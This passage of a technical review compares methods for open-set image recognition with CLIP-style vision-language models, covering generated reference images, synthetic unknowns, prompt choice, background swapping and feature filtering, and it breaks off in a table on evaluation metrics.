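The tiny spreads are hard to believe. Some splits of TinyImageNet are harder than others, and LMC's AUROC varies by 1.4 points between them. Liu and colleagues credit their corrections with reducing this variation by a factor of 10 to 100, but better descriptions would not make the splits equally hard. A simpler explanation is that they reported the averages as percentages and the spreads as fractions. The spread on TinyImageNet would then be 3 points, close to the 2.7 points of LMC's baseline and larger than the 2.5-point gain over LMC.

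Liu and colleagues give a woodpecker's beak as an example of a spurious-discriminative feature, but they run no experiment that changes the beak or any other cue. The corrections could even strengthen some background cues, because an encyclopedia entry on polar bears will mention ice, and the refined descriptions give more detail about where the object is.

### When pictures work better than names

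A reference picture is useful only if it represents its class better than the name does, or at least leads to different mistakes. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2025), in *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs*, compared classification by name and by picture on ImageNet. To classify with names, they matched each picture to text prompts as usual. To classify with pictures, they used k-nearest neighbours, which finds the $k$ labelled photographs whose vectors are closest to the test picture's and chooses the most common class among them. The labelled photographs came from ImageNet's training set, which has about 1,300 per class.

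The table shows accuracy on all of ImageNet's validation images and on a cleaned subset that excludes the roughly 27% whose labels annotators disagreed on.

| Model | Names, all | Photographs, all | Names, cleaned | Photographs, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 77.0% | 80.4% | 87.1% | 89.4% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 84.4% | 85.6% | 93.2% | 93.1% |
| SigLIP 2 | 85.0% | 86.6% | 92.9% | 93.1% |
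| DINOv2 ViT-g/14 | none | 83.3% | none | 91.6% |

Photographs do better on the full set, but for the two newer VLMs the advantage almost disappears on the cleaned subset, possibly because the training photographs' labels follow ImageNet's conventions and share its errors. If annotators often confused two animals in both sets, copying the label of a similar photograph would repeat the mistake and be scored as correct.

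In the last row, DINOv2 compared pictures better than the original CLIP did, but worse than the image encoders of OpenCLIP and SigLIP 2. A new version of LMC might therefore compare pictures better with the image encoder of a recent VLM. If it used the same VLM for the names, though, the two comparisons would be more likely to share mistakes.

This approach also needs many photographs. Volkov and colleagues repeated the test with SigLIP 2, using random samples of different sizes from the training photographs. The table shows the accuracy for each sample size at its best value of $k$.

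| Photographs per class | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 46.6% |
| 5 | 67.2% |
| 10 | 73.4% |
| 20 | 77.5% |
| 50 | 80.9% |
| 100 | 82.6% |
| 250 | 84.3% |
| 500 | 85.4% |
| All | 86.6% |

Names alone reach about 85%, and photographs do better only when there are more than some number between 250 and 500 per class. With ten per class, the number LMC generates, photographs are nearly 12 points behind names. The comparison is unfair to LMC, which had to distinguish only 20 known classes and their simulated competitors, not 1,000 classes. LMC also averages the similarities to a class's pictures, which may work better than voting when there are few pictures.

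But going from 10 photographs to 20 adds 4 points here, whereas generating 15 pictures instead of 10 made no difference to LMC. Perhaps 20 classes need fewer references. Or the generated pictures may resemble each other, so that the extra ones add little.

Classes vary widely around these averages. For some, names are 30 to 50 points more accurate than photographs, and for others the reverse is true. Volkov and colleagues find that visually diverse classes tend to do better with names. They give wigs as an example of a diverse class that suffers from having too few references. Wigs differ in colour, length and style, so a small set of photographs will miss many kinds that the word covers.

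Photographs should have the advantage when a class name is ambiguous or misleading. Replacing ImageNet's original class names with clearer ones raised SigLIP 2's accuracy from 81.1% to 83.5% when the prompt contained only the class name.

References can also fail when classes overlap. ImageNet has separate classes for bighorns and rams, but its ram photographs include both domestic sheep and wild bighorns. A test picture of a bighorn may therefore be closest to a bighorn labeled "ram", and such a match becomes more likely as references are added. Generated pictures avoid this problem because each one starts from a class name, but the generator can still draw the wrong animal.

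#### Choosing between the two answers

Volkov and colleagues combine a classifier that uses names with one that uses photographs. For each class, they measure each classifier's precision on the training set, which is how often it is right when it chooses that class. When the two classifiers disagree about a test picture, they use the answer from the classifier with the higher precision for the class it chose. In an invented example, the name classifier answers "bighorn" and the photograph classifier answers "ram". If 80% of the name classifier's "bighorn" answers were correct on the training set, and 65% of the photograph classifier's "ram" answers were correct, the final answer is "bighorn".

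The rule reached 86.9%, compared with 86.6% for photographs and 85.1% for names. Using the correct answers to choose the best option for each picture would give 95.6%. That figure is too generous as a target, because it also allows a different prompt and $k$ for every picture, which creates many chances to be right by luck.

These results are for closed-set classification. The finding that names and pictures fail on different classes should carry over to open-set tests, and it supports LMC's decision to use both. The precision rule is harder to carry over because it always returns a listed name and needs labelled photographs, which a system won't have for simulated classes. Its precision figures also exclude pictures of unknown classes, so "bighorn" could have a precision of 95% among listed animals and still be the label given to every ox. Volkov and colleagues did not test a spurious cue,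 so a class may do well with photographs partly because its backgrounds are consistent.

### Generated pictures compared with real ones

The photographs in that comparison were real, while LMC's references are generated. A classifier can distinguish the two using an encoder's image vectors. *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (2026) trained a linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors to detect generated pictures. When the training and test pictures came from the same collection, the classifier's mean average precision was 0.96 on one collection and 0.92 on another. A detector trained on the second collection scored only 0.42 on the first, so it had learned signs specific to certain generators or subjects. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026) reports that real and generated pictures separate in CLIP's vector space even without a trained detector.

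This separation need not harm a system like LMC. Suppose the average vector of the references for class $y$ is $\bar r_y = c_y + g$, where $c_y$ represents the class and $g$ is a "generated look" that all the pictures share. For a test picture with vector $v$,

$$v\cdot\bar r_y = v\cdot c_y + v\cdot g$$

The last term is the same for every class. Softmax depends only on differences between classes, so the term cancels out.

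The difference between real and generated images would not cancel out if the known classes had real references and the simulated classes had generated ones. Test pictures are real, so they would all move closer to the known classes, whether they belonged there or not. A system that uses both kinds of reference should therefore mix them in the same proportion for every class, or correct for the difference. A small amount of this bias can't be very damaging, since LMC improved slightly when Qu and colleagues added training photographs.

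Preserving the differences between classes matters more, and two studies of CIFAR-10 suggest that generated pictures mostly do this. *Exploring the Equivalence of Closed-Set Generative and Real Data Augmentation* (2025) trained a network to distinguish CIFAR-10 photographs from pictures made by a generator trained on those photographs. The network was right more than 98% of the time. But the two sets' features overlapped considerably in an ordinary classifier trained on the real photographs.

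*GenSyn10* (2026) recreates CIFAR-10 with 60,000 pictures from three image generators, in the same ten classes. Classifiers trained on the real CIFAR-10 identified up to 96.86% of the generated pictures correctly. But only about 24% of the generated pictures fell within the range of the real ones, and they covered only about 26% of that range. *GenSyn10* attributes these two low figures to smoother textures.

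The 96.86% result shows that a classifier trained on real frogs recognizes generated ones. LMC instead needs real frogs, including unusual ones, to resemble a few generated ones. If the generated pictures were all typical examples, they would do very well on the first test but could still make poor references. CIFAR-10 is also an easy case, because its ten classes are very different and its pictures are too small to show details such as a beetle's markings.

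Generated pictures have also worked as training data. In *CLUE* (2025), a classifier trained on real pictures reached an F1 score of 93.81% on a separate test set. Replacing up to 20% of the training pictures with generated ones improved the score, and it stayed above 90% with 80% replaced. However, a classifier trained on both real and generated pictures can learn to ignore the flaws in the generated ones. LMC involves no training, so it can't learn to do this.

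A few real photographs of each class allow a more direct check. *ChimeraLoRA* (2026), a method for generating training pictures, averages the CLIP vectors of 500 generated pictures of a class and measures the cosine similarity between that average and the average for four real ones. LMC also relies on an average of generated pictures, so this measure could help identify which of its classes have unsuitable references. But four photographs are a small sample, and if all four show a polar bear on snow, generated pictures with snow will score best.

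Another option is to collect real references for the unknown classes during use. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection* describes one such system, AdaNeg, which looks for likely unknowns among the test pictures and builds stand-ins for the unknown classes from them. These stand-ins match the unknown pictures that actually occur, which a list written in advance may not. But early mistakes could cause more mistakes. If AdaNeg wrongly treats a polar bear on grass as unknown, that picture could lead it to reject the next polar bear on grass.

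### Training on generated lookalikes

Generated pictures can also serve as training examples, in which case the system no longer needs them at test time. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025) take this approach with SeeCLIP, described in *The Finer the Better*. Unlike LMC, SeeCLIP needs photographs or drawings of the known classes. It also has to handle a change of visual domain. For example, it might be trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons, then tested on sketches of both known and unknown classes.

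Wang, Duan and colleagues argue that earlier systems generated unknowns that were too easy. A picture of a tiger would teach a model much more about the boundary of the class "cat" than a picture of a desk would. SeeCLIP therefore tries to generate pictures that resemble a known class as a whole but differ from it in some details.

#### Splitting a picture into parts

SeeCLIP learns four query vectors that pick out different patches of a picture. If $f_i$ is the vector that CLIP's image encoder produces for patch $i$ and $q^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th query, the patch receives the weight

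$$\omega_i^{(k)} = \frac{e^{\,q^{(k)}\cdot f_i}}{\sum_j e^{\,q^{(k)}\cdot f_j}}, \qquad v^{(k)} = \sum_i \omega_i^{(k)} f_i$$

The weighted sum $v^{(k)}$ is a "semantic token" meant to represent one part of the object. In an elephant example, the four queries focused on the ear, tusk, trunk and hind leg, although nobody had labelled these parts.

SeeCLIP inserts the four tokens and a token for the visual domain into the text prompt, before the class name, so the prompt for "elephant" also carries information about trunks and tusks. A separate prompt, which represents everything unknown, contains the domain token, three learned vectors and a learned label for "unknown".

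#### Making the lookalikes

SeeCLIP creates an artificial unknown by adding a little random noise to each of the four tokens and passing them to Stable Diffusion, an image generator, with two text prompts. The positive prompt describes an image of "an unknown class" in the given domain, and the negative prompt lists all the known classes. The generator steers the image towards the first and away from the second. The noisy tokens keep the result similar to the original animal, while the negative prompt should stop it from being that animal.

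For a bighorn, the ideal result would be an unfamiliar animal with horns, since this would teach the model that horns alone don't identify a bighorn. But the procedure doesn't ensure that the horns remain. The noise affects all four parts equally, and moving away from the word "bighorn" may also mean moving away from horns. Moving away from "polar bear" could also remove the snow, in which case the model would never be trained on an unknown object on snow.

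#### The training losses

CLIP's own encoders stay fixed. SeeCLIP trains the queries, the unknown prompt and the layers that turn tokens into parts of a prompt, using a sum of four losses:

$$L = L_{\text{ali}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{rep}} + 0.3\,L_{\text{coh}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{reg}}$$

- The alignment loss $L_{\text{ali}}$ pulls each picture towards the prompt for its class and away from the others, much as in CLIP's original training.
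- The repulsion loss $L_{\text{rep}}$ should keep the unknown prompt away from pictures of known classes.
- The cohesion loss $L_{\text{coh}}$ is the squared distance between the unknown prompt and the average of the known prompts. It stops the unknown prompt from drifting so far away that it matches nothing.
- The regularisation loss $L_{\text{reg}}$ penalises large values in the tokens, so that the model uses only the parts that help.

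The printed formula for the repulsion loss seems to be wrong. With $u$ for the unknown prompt and $x_c$ for the pictures of class $c$, it reads

$$L_{\text{rep}} = \sum_{c=1}^{C}\max\bigl(0,\ \delta - \text{sim}(u, x_c)\bigr), \qquad \delta = 0.2$$

Under this formula, a similarity of 0.5 gives a loss of zero, while a similarity of 0.1 gives a loss of 0.1. Training would therefore pull the unknown prompt towards the known pictures whenever it was too far away. Pushing it away would require $\text{sim}(u, x_c) - \delta$, unless "sim" means a distance here. Anyone reproducing SeeCLIP would need to check how the code calculates this loss.

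At test time, SeeCLIP compares the picture with all the prompts and rejects it if the unknown prompt matches best.

#### Results across visual domains

Wang, Duan and colleagues tested SeeCLIP on five collections, each time training on all but one visual domain or source and testing on the one held back. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy on known classes, followed by the H-score, which is the harmonic mean of that accuracy and the accuracy on unknown pictures. The H-score is low if either accuracy is low. ODG-CLIP is an earlier system that also trains on pictures from a diffusion model.

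| Collection | CLIP | ODG-CLIP | SeeCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 95.2%, 76.8% | 99.5%, 99.7% | 99.9%, 100.0% |
| VLCS | 91.8%, 72.9% | 95.7%, 86.5% | 98.3%, 89.5% |
| Office-Home | 81.4%, 63.6% | 98.3%, 96.1% | 99.5%, 99.0% |
| Multi-Dataset | 77.9%, 72.2% | 84.6%, 90.0% | 88.7%, 92.8% |
| Mini-DomainNet | 84.5%, 68.9% | 95.7%, 94.5% | 98.9%, 97.1% |

SeeCLIP leads on every dataset, but its average lead is smaller than the paper claims. Wang, Duan and colleagues report average gains of 3% in accuracy and about 5% in H-score over ODG-CLIP, the best earlier system. They give ODG-CLIP's averages as 94.23% and 90.84%, but its results on the five datasets average 94.77% and 93.36%. With the corrected averages, SeeCLIP gains about 2.3 points on both measures.

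We can combine two of the paper's ablations to see how much the generated pictures contribute. One removes the generated pictures from SeeCLIP, and the other replaces them with pictures made by other methods. The table gives the average H-score over the four collections other than VLCS.

| Source of the artificial unknowns | Average H-score |
|---|---|
| None | 93.5% |
| OpenGAN | 88.8% |
| Cumix | 91.4% |
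| ODG-CLIP | 95.7% |
| SeeCLIP | 97.2% |

Adding pictures from OpenGAN or Cumix gave worse results than adding none. Wang, Duan and colleagues describe these pictures as semantically ambiguous. They consider ODG-CLIP's pictures too different from the known classes, but these still raised the H-score by about 2.3 points. SeeCLIP's pictures, which look more like the known classes, added another 1.5. So most of the benefit comes from having clear pictures of something unknown, and a smaller part from making them resemble the known classes.

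None of the experiments isolates a spurious cue. In the elephant example, the queries focus on the animal, but they can select any patch, including snow or water, and a few chosen examples do not show how often they select the background. The change of domain provides some indirect evidence, since sketches usually have little or no background and a model that depended heavily on photographic backgrounds should do badly on them. But sketches also differ from photographs in colour, texture and outline, and CLIP already named 95% of the known objects in PACS correctly without SeeCLIP's training.

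UTL, the system that Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) present in *Unknown Text Learning for CLIP-Based Few-Shot Open-Set Recognition*, learns words for the unknown from labelled pictures of known classes, without artificial pictures. It forms each word as a weighted sum of 100 basis vectors, which it derives from the vectors of 1,000 class names, so the learned words stay within the range of real ones. During training, the target probability of the unknown words is a small constant for every known picture. This trains them to match known pictures weakly, without outscoring the known names. With 16 pictures per known class, UTL had an OSCR of 85.2% on TinyImageNet, compared with 80.6% for LMC, but it was 0.1 to 1.1 points behind LMC on the three CIFAR tests. Small differences mean little, because the two systems used different CLIP encoders and, according to the UTL paper's supplement, the LMC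 figures come from the original LMC paper. UTL and SeeCLIP have no test in common. SeeCLIP's lookalikes could in principle show the model a particular shared feature, such as horns on another animal, whereas UTL is trained without any pictures of unknown objects. The tests in the supplement do not vary a spurious cue either.

#### Other ways to generate unknowns

*BOOD* (2025) starts from known pictures whose features lie close to the boundary between two classes. It moves those features in small steps until they cross the boundary, then a little further. A diffusion model generates pictures from the altered features, which replace the class name in its prompt, and a detector trains on these pictures as unknowns. Because the boundary lies between known classes, some of the pictures may look like a mixture of two known animals, such as a bighorn and a hog, instead of a plausible third one,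 such as an ox.

*Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) focuses more on surroundings. A multimodal language model labels everything except the main object in a picture from a known class, and a diffusion model then generates pictures of unknowns close to the known classes. The method uses these pictures to fine-tune the text vectors of some added names and a small layer on top of CLIP's image encoder. For a photograph of a polar bear, the labels might be "snow" and "ice", so the training could include snowy scenes without a bear, which would address the case of the empty snowfield. The bird-free scenes of water and land that Ming, Yin and Li used would be a good test of whether it does. The training might also weaken the link between snow and "polar bear" in CLIP's vectors, and testing that would require known animals on unusual backgrounds, such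 as those in CounterAnimal.

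## Methods that need neither simulated classes nor reference images

Some researchers try to weaken links such as the one between snow and "polar bear" without using simulated classes or reference images. They change the wording of the prompts, the backgrounds in the training images or the embedding of the test image. Most of these methods come from research on spurious features, where researchers report worst-group accuracy instead of AUROC. One measure can rise while the other falls, so these methods are hard to compare with LMC.

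### Naming the background in the prompt

*PerceptionCLIP* (An, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) has CLIP estimate a picture's context before it chooses a class. On Waterbirds, the contexts are "on land" and "on water", and CLIP compares the picture with every combination of class and context, such as "a photo of a waterbird, on land".

Let $s(y,z)$ be the scaled similarity between the picture and the prompt for class $y$ in context $z$. PerceptionCLIP first estimates how likely each context is, then averages the class probabilities over the contexts:

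$$\hat p(z) = \frac{\sum_y e^{\,s(y,z)/\tau}}{\sum_{z'}\sum_y e^{\,s(y,z')/\tau}}, \qquad p(y) = \sum_z \hat p(z)\,\frac{e^{\,s(y,z)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\,s(y',z)}}$$

A temperature $\tau$ above 1 makes the estimate of the context less certain. An and colleagues usually got better results with $\tau$ set to 3 or 5, because CLIP often infers the wrong context. When they altered half of a set of ImageNet pictures, for example by turning them upside down, CLIP classified pictures as altered or unaltered with about 74% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

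In an invented example, an image shows a waterbird on land. Without a context, its scaled similarities are 2 for "waterbird" and 3 for "landbird", so "waterbird" gets a probability of 27%. With "on land" added, the similarities are 4 and 3, and with "on water" they are 2 and 1.5. At a temperature of 1, "on land" gets 86% of the context probability, and the probability of "waterbird" rises to 72%.

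The improvement in this example depends on how the text encoder combines words. If the vector of "a waterbird, on land" were the sum of a bird part and a land part, "on land" would add the same amount to both classes' scores. Softmax would cancel that amount, and "waterbird" would stay at 27%. So naming the context can help only if it affects some class prompts more than others. That is plausible here, because "landbird" already suggests land and "waterbird" does not.

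The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. The last column uses a longer list of backgrounds that includes forest.

| CLIP encoder | No context | Land or water | Longer list |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 16.1% | 16.1% | 35.7% |
| ViT-B/32 | 47.3% | 66.1% | 60.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 26.8% | 16.1% | 41.1% |
| ViT-L/14 | 44.6% | 44.9% | 61.1% |

Naming only land and water clearly helped one encoder and made another worse. The longer list helped all four but lowered their average accuracy, by 8.7 points for ViT-B/32. Results were also mixed on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits in which the task is to recognise blond hair and the spurious feature is gender. Adding gender to the prompts raised worst-group accuracy from 73.9% to 80.4% for ResNet-50 but lowered it from 77.4% to 74.3% for ViT-L/14.

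Part of the benefit may come from changing the prompt, whatever the change is. On altered ImageNet pictures, naming the right alteration in the prompt raised accuracy by 1.16 points on average, compared with 0.64 points for adding a random string of characters and 0.57 for naming the wrong alteration.

The user also has to know which contexts matter, although a language model can suggest some. PerceptionCLIP still divides all the probability among the listed classes, so it has no new way to reject an image from an unlisted class, such as an ox.

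### Choosing the prompt that separates the classes most

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, avoid naming the context. They start with 80 general prompt templates and choose one for each picture. If $s_{j,i}$ is the cosine similarity between the picture and class $i$ in template $j$, the template's separation score is

$$\sigma_j = \max_i s_{j,i} - \min_i s_{j,i}$$

SAGE classifies the picture with the template that has the highest separation score.

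Ye and colleagues argue that a spurious feature brings a prompt's class scores close together, so a large gap indicates a less biased prompt. Their own theorem does not fit this argument well. It describes a biased model that gives the true class a probability near zero, which would produce a large gap in favor of the wrong class. If one template strongly links land with "landbird", SAGE might choose that template for a waterbird on land. With more than two classes, the score also depends only on the best and worst matches, not on the runner-up, which is usually the class that causes the error.

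The experimental evidence is better. On CelebA, templates with higher separation scores tended to have higher worst-group accuracy in all five models tested. The next table gives worst-group accuracy averaged over those models. RoboShot prompts a language model for likely spurious features and uses the output to adjust the image vectors. TIE\* removes the influence of spurious features that the user names. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and VLCS combines four collections of photographs.

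| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | PACS | VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary zero-shot | 36.7% | 75.3% | 75.5% | 23.0% |
| RoboShot | 41.5% | 79.5% | 78.0% | 30.1% |
| TIE\* | 38.4% | 69.8% | 77.2% | 31.7% |
| SAGE | 44.9% | 80.6% | 81.9% | 33.8% |

SAGE has the best averages, but on Waterbirds it was the best method for only one of the five models. A template chosen at random reached 40.1% on Waterbirds, so the separation score accounts for somewhat more than half of SAGE's gain over ordinary zero-shot classification. For CLIP's ResNet-50, SAGE reached 41.3%, compared with 45.8% for a random template and 48.4% for the average of all 80 templates.

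These figures are not comparable with those for PerceptionCLIP. For ordinary zero-shot classification on Waterbirds with ViT-B/32, Ye and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 27.5%, while An and colleagues report 47.3%. With ResNet-50, Ye and colleagues report the higher figure, 41.0% compared with 16.1%. Differences in prompt wording or other details of the set-up seem to change accuracy by more than most of the gains from either method.

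SAGE could make pictures of unknown classes harder to reject. With two classes, the softmax probability depends only on the gap between them, so the template with the largest gap also gives the highest closed-set score. If the class list is bighorn and hog, SAGE would score a picture of an ox with whichever of the 80 templates gave the highest confidence in either class. Confidence would also rise for pictures of known classes, and only an open-set test could show which effect is larger.

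### Exchanging backgrounds during training

Unlike rewording a prompt, training on objects with swapped backgrounds can change what the image encoder represents. *BackMix* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to open-set recognition and considers both unknown objects on familiar backgrounds and known objects on unfamiliar ones.

They first tested the idea on COCO photographs, with 12 known and 6 unknown classes. COCO includes exact object outlines, so they could cut out each object and put it on grey or on another photograph's background. They trained a small network on each version and used its highest softmax probability to reject unknowns. In the last two columns of the table, the known test objects have new backgrounds, while the unknown pictures are unchanged.

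| Training pictures | Accuracy, ordinary pictures | AUROC, ordinary pictures | Accuracy, new backgrounds | AUROC, new backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.1% | 67.2% | 69.3% | 59.0% |
| Objects on grey | 17.9% | 52.7% | 30.2% | 53.0% |
| Objects on other backgrounds | 76.4% | 69.5% | 87.3% | 83.6% |

Training on plain grey backgrounds failed because the network never learned to ignore a real background. Exchanging backgrounds worked much better, but on ordinary pictures it raised AUROC by only 2.3 points and lowered accuracy by 3.7. AUROC reached 83.6%, compared with 59.0%, in a test where only the known objects had been cut out and pasted. That larger gain may only reflect greater confidence in pictures that look pasted, since the network was trained on pasted objects.

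Another of their tests avoids this problem by putting both known and unknown objects on grey backgrounds. Exchanged backgrounds raised AUROC in this test from 64.7% to 81.0%, so pasting marks do not explain the whole improvement.

#### How BackMix works without outlines

Most datasets have no exact outlines, so BackMix estimates where the object is from a class activation map, a heat map of the regions that support the network's answer. For each training picture, it then does the following:

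1. It picks another picture from the same batch and blanks out the quarter of its pixels that the heat map rates highest.
2. It cuts a square from that picture, half as wide and half as high as the whole.
3. It pastes the square into the training picture and keeps the training picture's label.

With $x_T$ for the training picture, $x_B$ for the other picture, $M$ for the pasted square and $C$ for the blanked-out pixels, the result is

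$$\tilde x = M\odot(1-C)\odot x_B + (1-M)\odot x_T$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The heat maps are poor at first and improve as the network learns. BackMix replaces only a quarter of each picture and may cover part of the object, so it exchanges backgrounds much less thoroughly than the COCO experiment did.

Wang, Mu and colleagues also explain why this should help with unknown objects. Many networks average their features over the whole picture before classifying it. If a share $\lambda$ of the picture shows the object, the average is

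$$z = \lambda z_{\text{object}} + (1-\lambda)z_{\text{background}}$$

When the background no longer predicts the class, training pushes $z_{\text{background}}$ towards zero or into directions that the object features do not use. The pasted patches thus act as examples from outside the known classes, and the network may also respond weakly to other unfamiliar things.

#### The gains from BackMix

The next table gives AUROC before and after adding BackMix to ordinary softmax training and to CSSR, a stronger open-set method.

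| Test | Softmax | Softmax with BackMix | CSSR | CSSR with BackMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 67.7% | 91.3% | 90.7% | 94.2% |
| CIFAR+10 | 81.6% | 91.9% | 91.5% | 96.4% |
| CIFAR+50 | 80.5% | 91.6% | 90.9% | 95.7% |
| TinyImageNet | 57.7% | 80.4% | 80.6% | 83.1% |

The gain of 23.6 points for softmax on CIFAR-10 is probably largely due to a weak baseline. When all CIFAR-10 classes were known and CIFAR-100 classes were unknown, ordinary softmax training reached 86.3%, and BackMix added 5.0 points. On ImageNet30, a set of larger photographs in 30 classes, it added 1.4 points. The gains of 2.5 to 4.9 points for CSSR better indicate how much BackMix improves a good system.

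BackMix helps less with CLIP. Wang, Mu and colleagues combined it with CoOp, which learns the wording of CLIP's prompts from labelled images. With 16 images of each CIFAR-10 class, AUROC against CIFAR-100 rose from 91.1% to 91.6%. Learning a prompt leaves CLIP's encoders unchanged, so the training can change how much snow affects an image's match with the prompt, but it cannot remove snow from the image vector.

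### Replacing the whole background

*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) introduces AutoBackSwap, which swaps image backgrounds to train an ordinary classifier, whereas COVAR swapped them to test CLIP. AutoBackSwap first trains a small network to mark the object on a grid of 16 by 16 patches. For Waterbirds, one person labelled 287 pictures to train this network in a little over four hours. The system then cuts out every object, fills the hole in each background with an image generator and pastes the objects onto randomly chosen backgrounds.

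AutoBackSwap uses a strict mask to cut out the object and a generous one to remove it from the background, so that little background comes along with the object and no part of the object stays behind. The quality of the filling where the object was removed matters less, since using the image's average colour instead of the generator lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by only about 2 points.

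AutoBackSwap is most useful when the training images contain no exceptions to the spurious correlation. Roder and Schweighofer removed all waterbirds on land and landbirds on water from the Waterbirds training set. Worst-group accuracy was then 33.4% with ordinary training and 27.6% with the method of Sagawa and colleagues, which needs such exceptions. AutoBackSwap reached about 92%, compared with 79.1% for the best competing method, which used exact outlines of every bird.

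They also tested three large models not trained on these datasets. The first, SAM 3, outlines whatever object a user names, and its prediction was the class with the largest outlined area. The second was the CLIP model ViT-bigG/14, trained on LAION-2B. The third, Qwen3-VL-Thinking, is a multimodal language model that reasons before it answers, and it received the instruction "Ignore the background for your answer." The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and on the hardest many-to-many version of Spawrious. Spawrious is a set of generated pictures of four dog breeds, and in this version pairs of breeds swap backgrounds between training and test.

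| Model | Waterbirds, no exceptions in training | Spawrious |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 33.4% | 51.3% |
| AutoBackSwap | about 92% | 64.3% |
| SAM 3 | 38.0% | 64.0% |
| CLIP | 31.5% | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-Thinking | 70.6% | 73.8% |

Qwen3-VL-Thinking did much worse on Waterbirds without the instruction to ignore the background. Even with the instruction, it misnamed 29% of the worst group. The image encoder may be partly responsible, as it probably was for Qwen2-VL.

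CLIP did worst on Waterbirds and best on Spawrious. Roder and Schweighofer suggest that it did well on Spawrious because dogs are common in its training data and these breeds have no strong link with particular backgrounds. The wording of the Waterbirds class names may also have affected the results.

AutoBackSwap addresses only backgrounds, so a classifier trained with it could still accept an ox because of its horns. Roder and Schweighofer did not design it to reject unknown classes.

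### Filtering the picture's vector

Cues that belong to the object itself need a different approach. In *Beyond Retraining*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) found that CLIP matches nearly all pictures of keyboards to "computer" when "keyboard" is not on the list of classes. For more than half of the unknown classes in Office-Home, a collection of everyday objects, CLIP similarly tended to pick a particular known class. Some earlier methods retrain the model to push such pictures away from the known classes. Li and colleagues argue that this damages useful knowledge, because keyboards and computers are related.

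Their system leaves the model unchanged. It needs the known names and an unlabelled collection of pictures that includes unknown objects. For each picture, it calculates the entropy of CLIP's class probabilities:

$$S = -\sum_c p_c\log p_c$$

Entropy is low when one class gets most of the probability and high when CLIP spreads it over many. The system treats high entropy as a sign that the object is unknown.

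#### An adaptive threshold

The best threshold differs between datasets, so a component called BGAT estimates it from the collection. Most known pictures have an entropy close to zero, which makes the distribution very lopsided. BGAT first applies a Box-Cox transformation, which makes it more symmetrical:

$$S^{(\lambda)} = \frac{S^\lambda-1}{\lambda}, \qquad \text{or } \log S \text{ if } \lambda = 0$$

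It then fits two bell curves to the transformed values, one for known and one for unknown pictures, and places the threshold halfway between their means. The point where the curves cross would be a better threshold in theory, but it depends on the curves' widths, which are harder to estimate than their means.

This works only if the two groups form separate humps. If a collection contained very few unknown objects, the second curve might instead fit known animals in unusual places. Polar bears on grass could then end up above the threshold.

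#### The filter

SUFF, the second component, looks for directions in CLIP's vector space that are typical of unknown pictures. It selects the pictures whose entropy is well above the threshold and applies singular value decomposition to find the main directions their vectors share. It does the same for pictures with very low entropy, which are probably known.

Let $P$ be the projection onto the unknown directions, and let $s_u$ and $s_k$ be the cosine similarities between a picture's vector $x$ and its projections onto the unknown and known directions. The filtered vector is

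$$x^* = x - \alpha Px, \qquad \alpha = \frac{e^{s_u}}{e^{s_k}+e^{s_u}}$$

Because $s_u$ and $s_k$ lie between 0 and 1, $\alpha$ is always between 0.27 and 0.73. Every picture, including those of known classes, therefore loses at least about a quarter of its unknown component.

To see how this affects a keyboard, let $t$ be the text vector for "computer". Before the vectors are rescaled to the same length, the similarity becomes

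$$x^*\cdot t = x\cdot t - \alpha\,(Px)\cdot t$$

If the unknown directions include one for keys, and "computer" also has a component in that direction, a picture of a keyboard matches "computer" less well after filtering. Its entropy rises, and the system may reject it. Pictures of real computers with visible keys also match "computer" somewhat less well. To limit this effect, the system recalculates the entropy and the threshold after filtering but classifies the accepted pictures using their original vectors.

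The same process could make CLIP less likely to mistake an ox for a bighorn because of its horns, but only if horns appear among the selected unknown pictures. When CLIP confidently labels an ox "bighorn", the prediction has low entropy, so SUFF would not select that picture. Li and colleagues intend the selection to include such difficult cases, but the entropy rule excludes the most confident errors, so the filter has to learn about them from other unknown pictures with similar features.

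Li and colleagues report that their system matched or outperformed methods that retrain the model, on nine datasets and with CLIP, SigLIP and ALIGN. The significance of such results depends heavily on which methods are compared. On Office-Home, methods without a VLM averaged between 64.6% and 70.6%, while UOTA, which trains CLIP on the same unlabelled pictures, averaged 80.4%. Beating the methods without a VLM may therefore show little more than the strength of CLIP. Office-Home's pictures also vary in style, from clip art to photographs, so a better result there cannot be attributed to any one cue.

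Training a VLM on unlabelled pictures can also make false recognition worse. In *Vocabulary-Incomplete Unsupervised Vision-Language Model Adaptation*, Qin, Tang and colleagues (2026) consider a collection that includes classes missing from the list. CLIP gives pictures of these classes names from the list, so training it on its own answers reinforces the error. Qin and colleagues reduce this by clustering the pictures and also training with artificial names for the clusters. On a set of textures, their method was 10 points more accurate on the missing classes than the best other adaptation method. Their results are not comparable with SUFF's, because the model is given the missing names at test time and has to use them instead of rejecting the pictures.

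### Why worst-group accuracy and AUROC can disagree

Worst-group accuracy depends only on the classes the model assigns to known pictures, and AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. The next table shows how the two measures can diverge. It uses invented scores for four known pictures, one from each Waterbirds group, and two unknown pictures. A new prompt makes the model classify the waterbird on land correctly, while adding "lake" as a simulated class mainly lowers the score of one of the unknown pictures, an empty lake.

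| Picture | At first | With the new prompt | With "lake" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | right, 0.95 | right, 0.95 | right, 0.93 |
| Landbird on land | right, 0.95 | right, 0.95 | right, 0.93 |
| Landbird on water | right, 0.75 | right, 0.75 | right, 0.70 |
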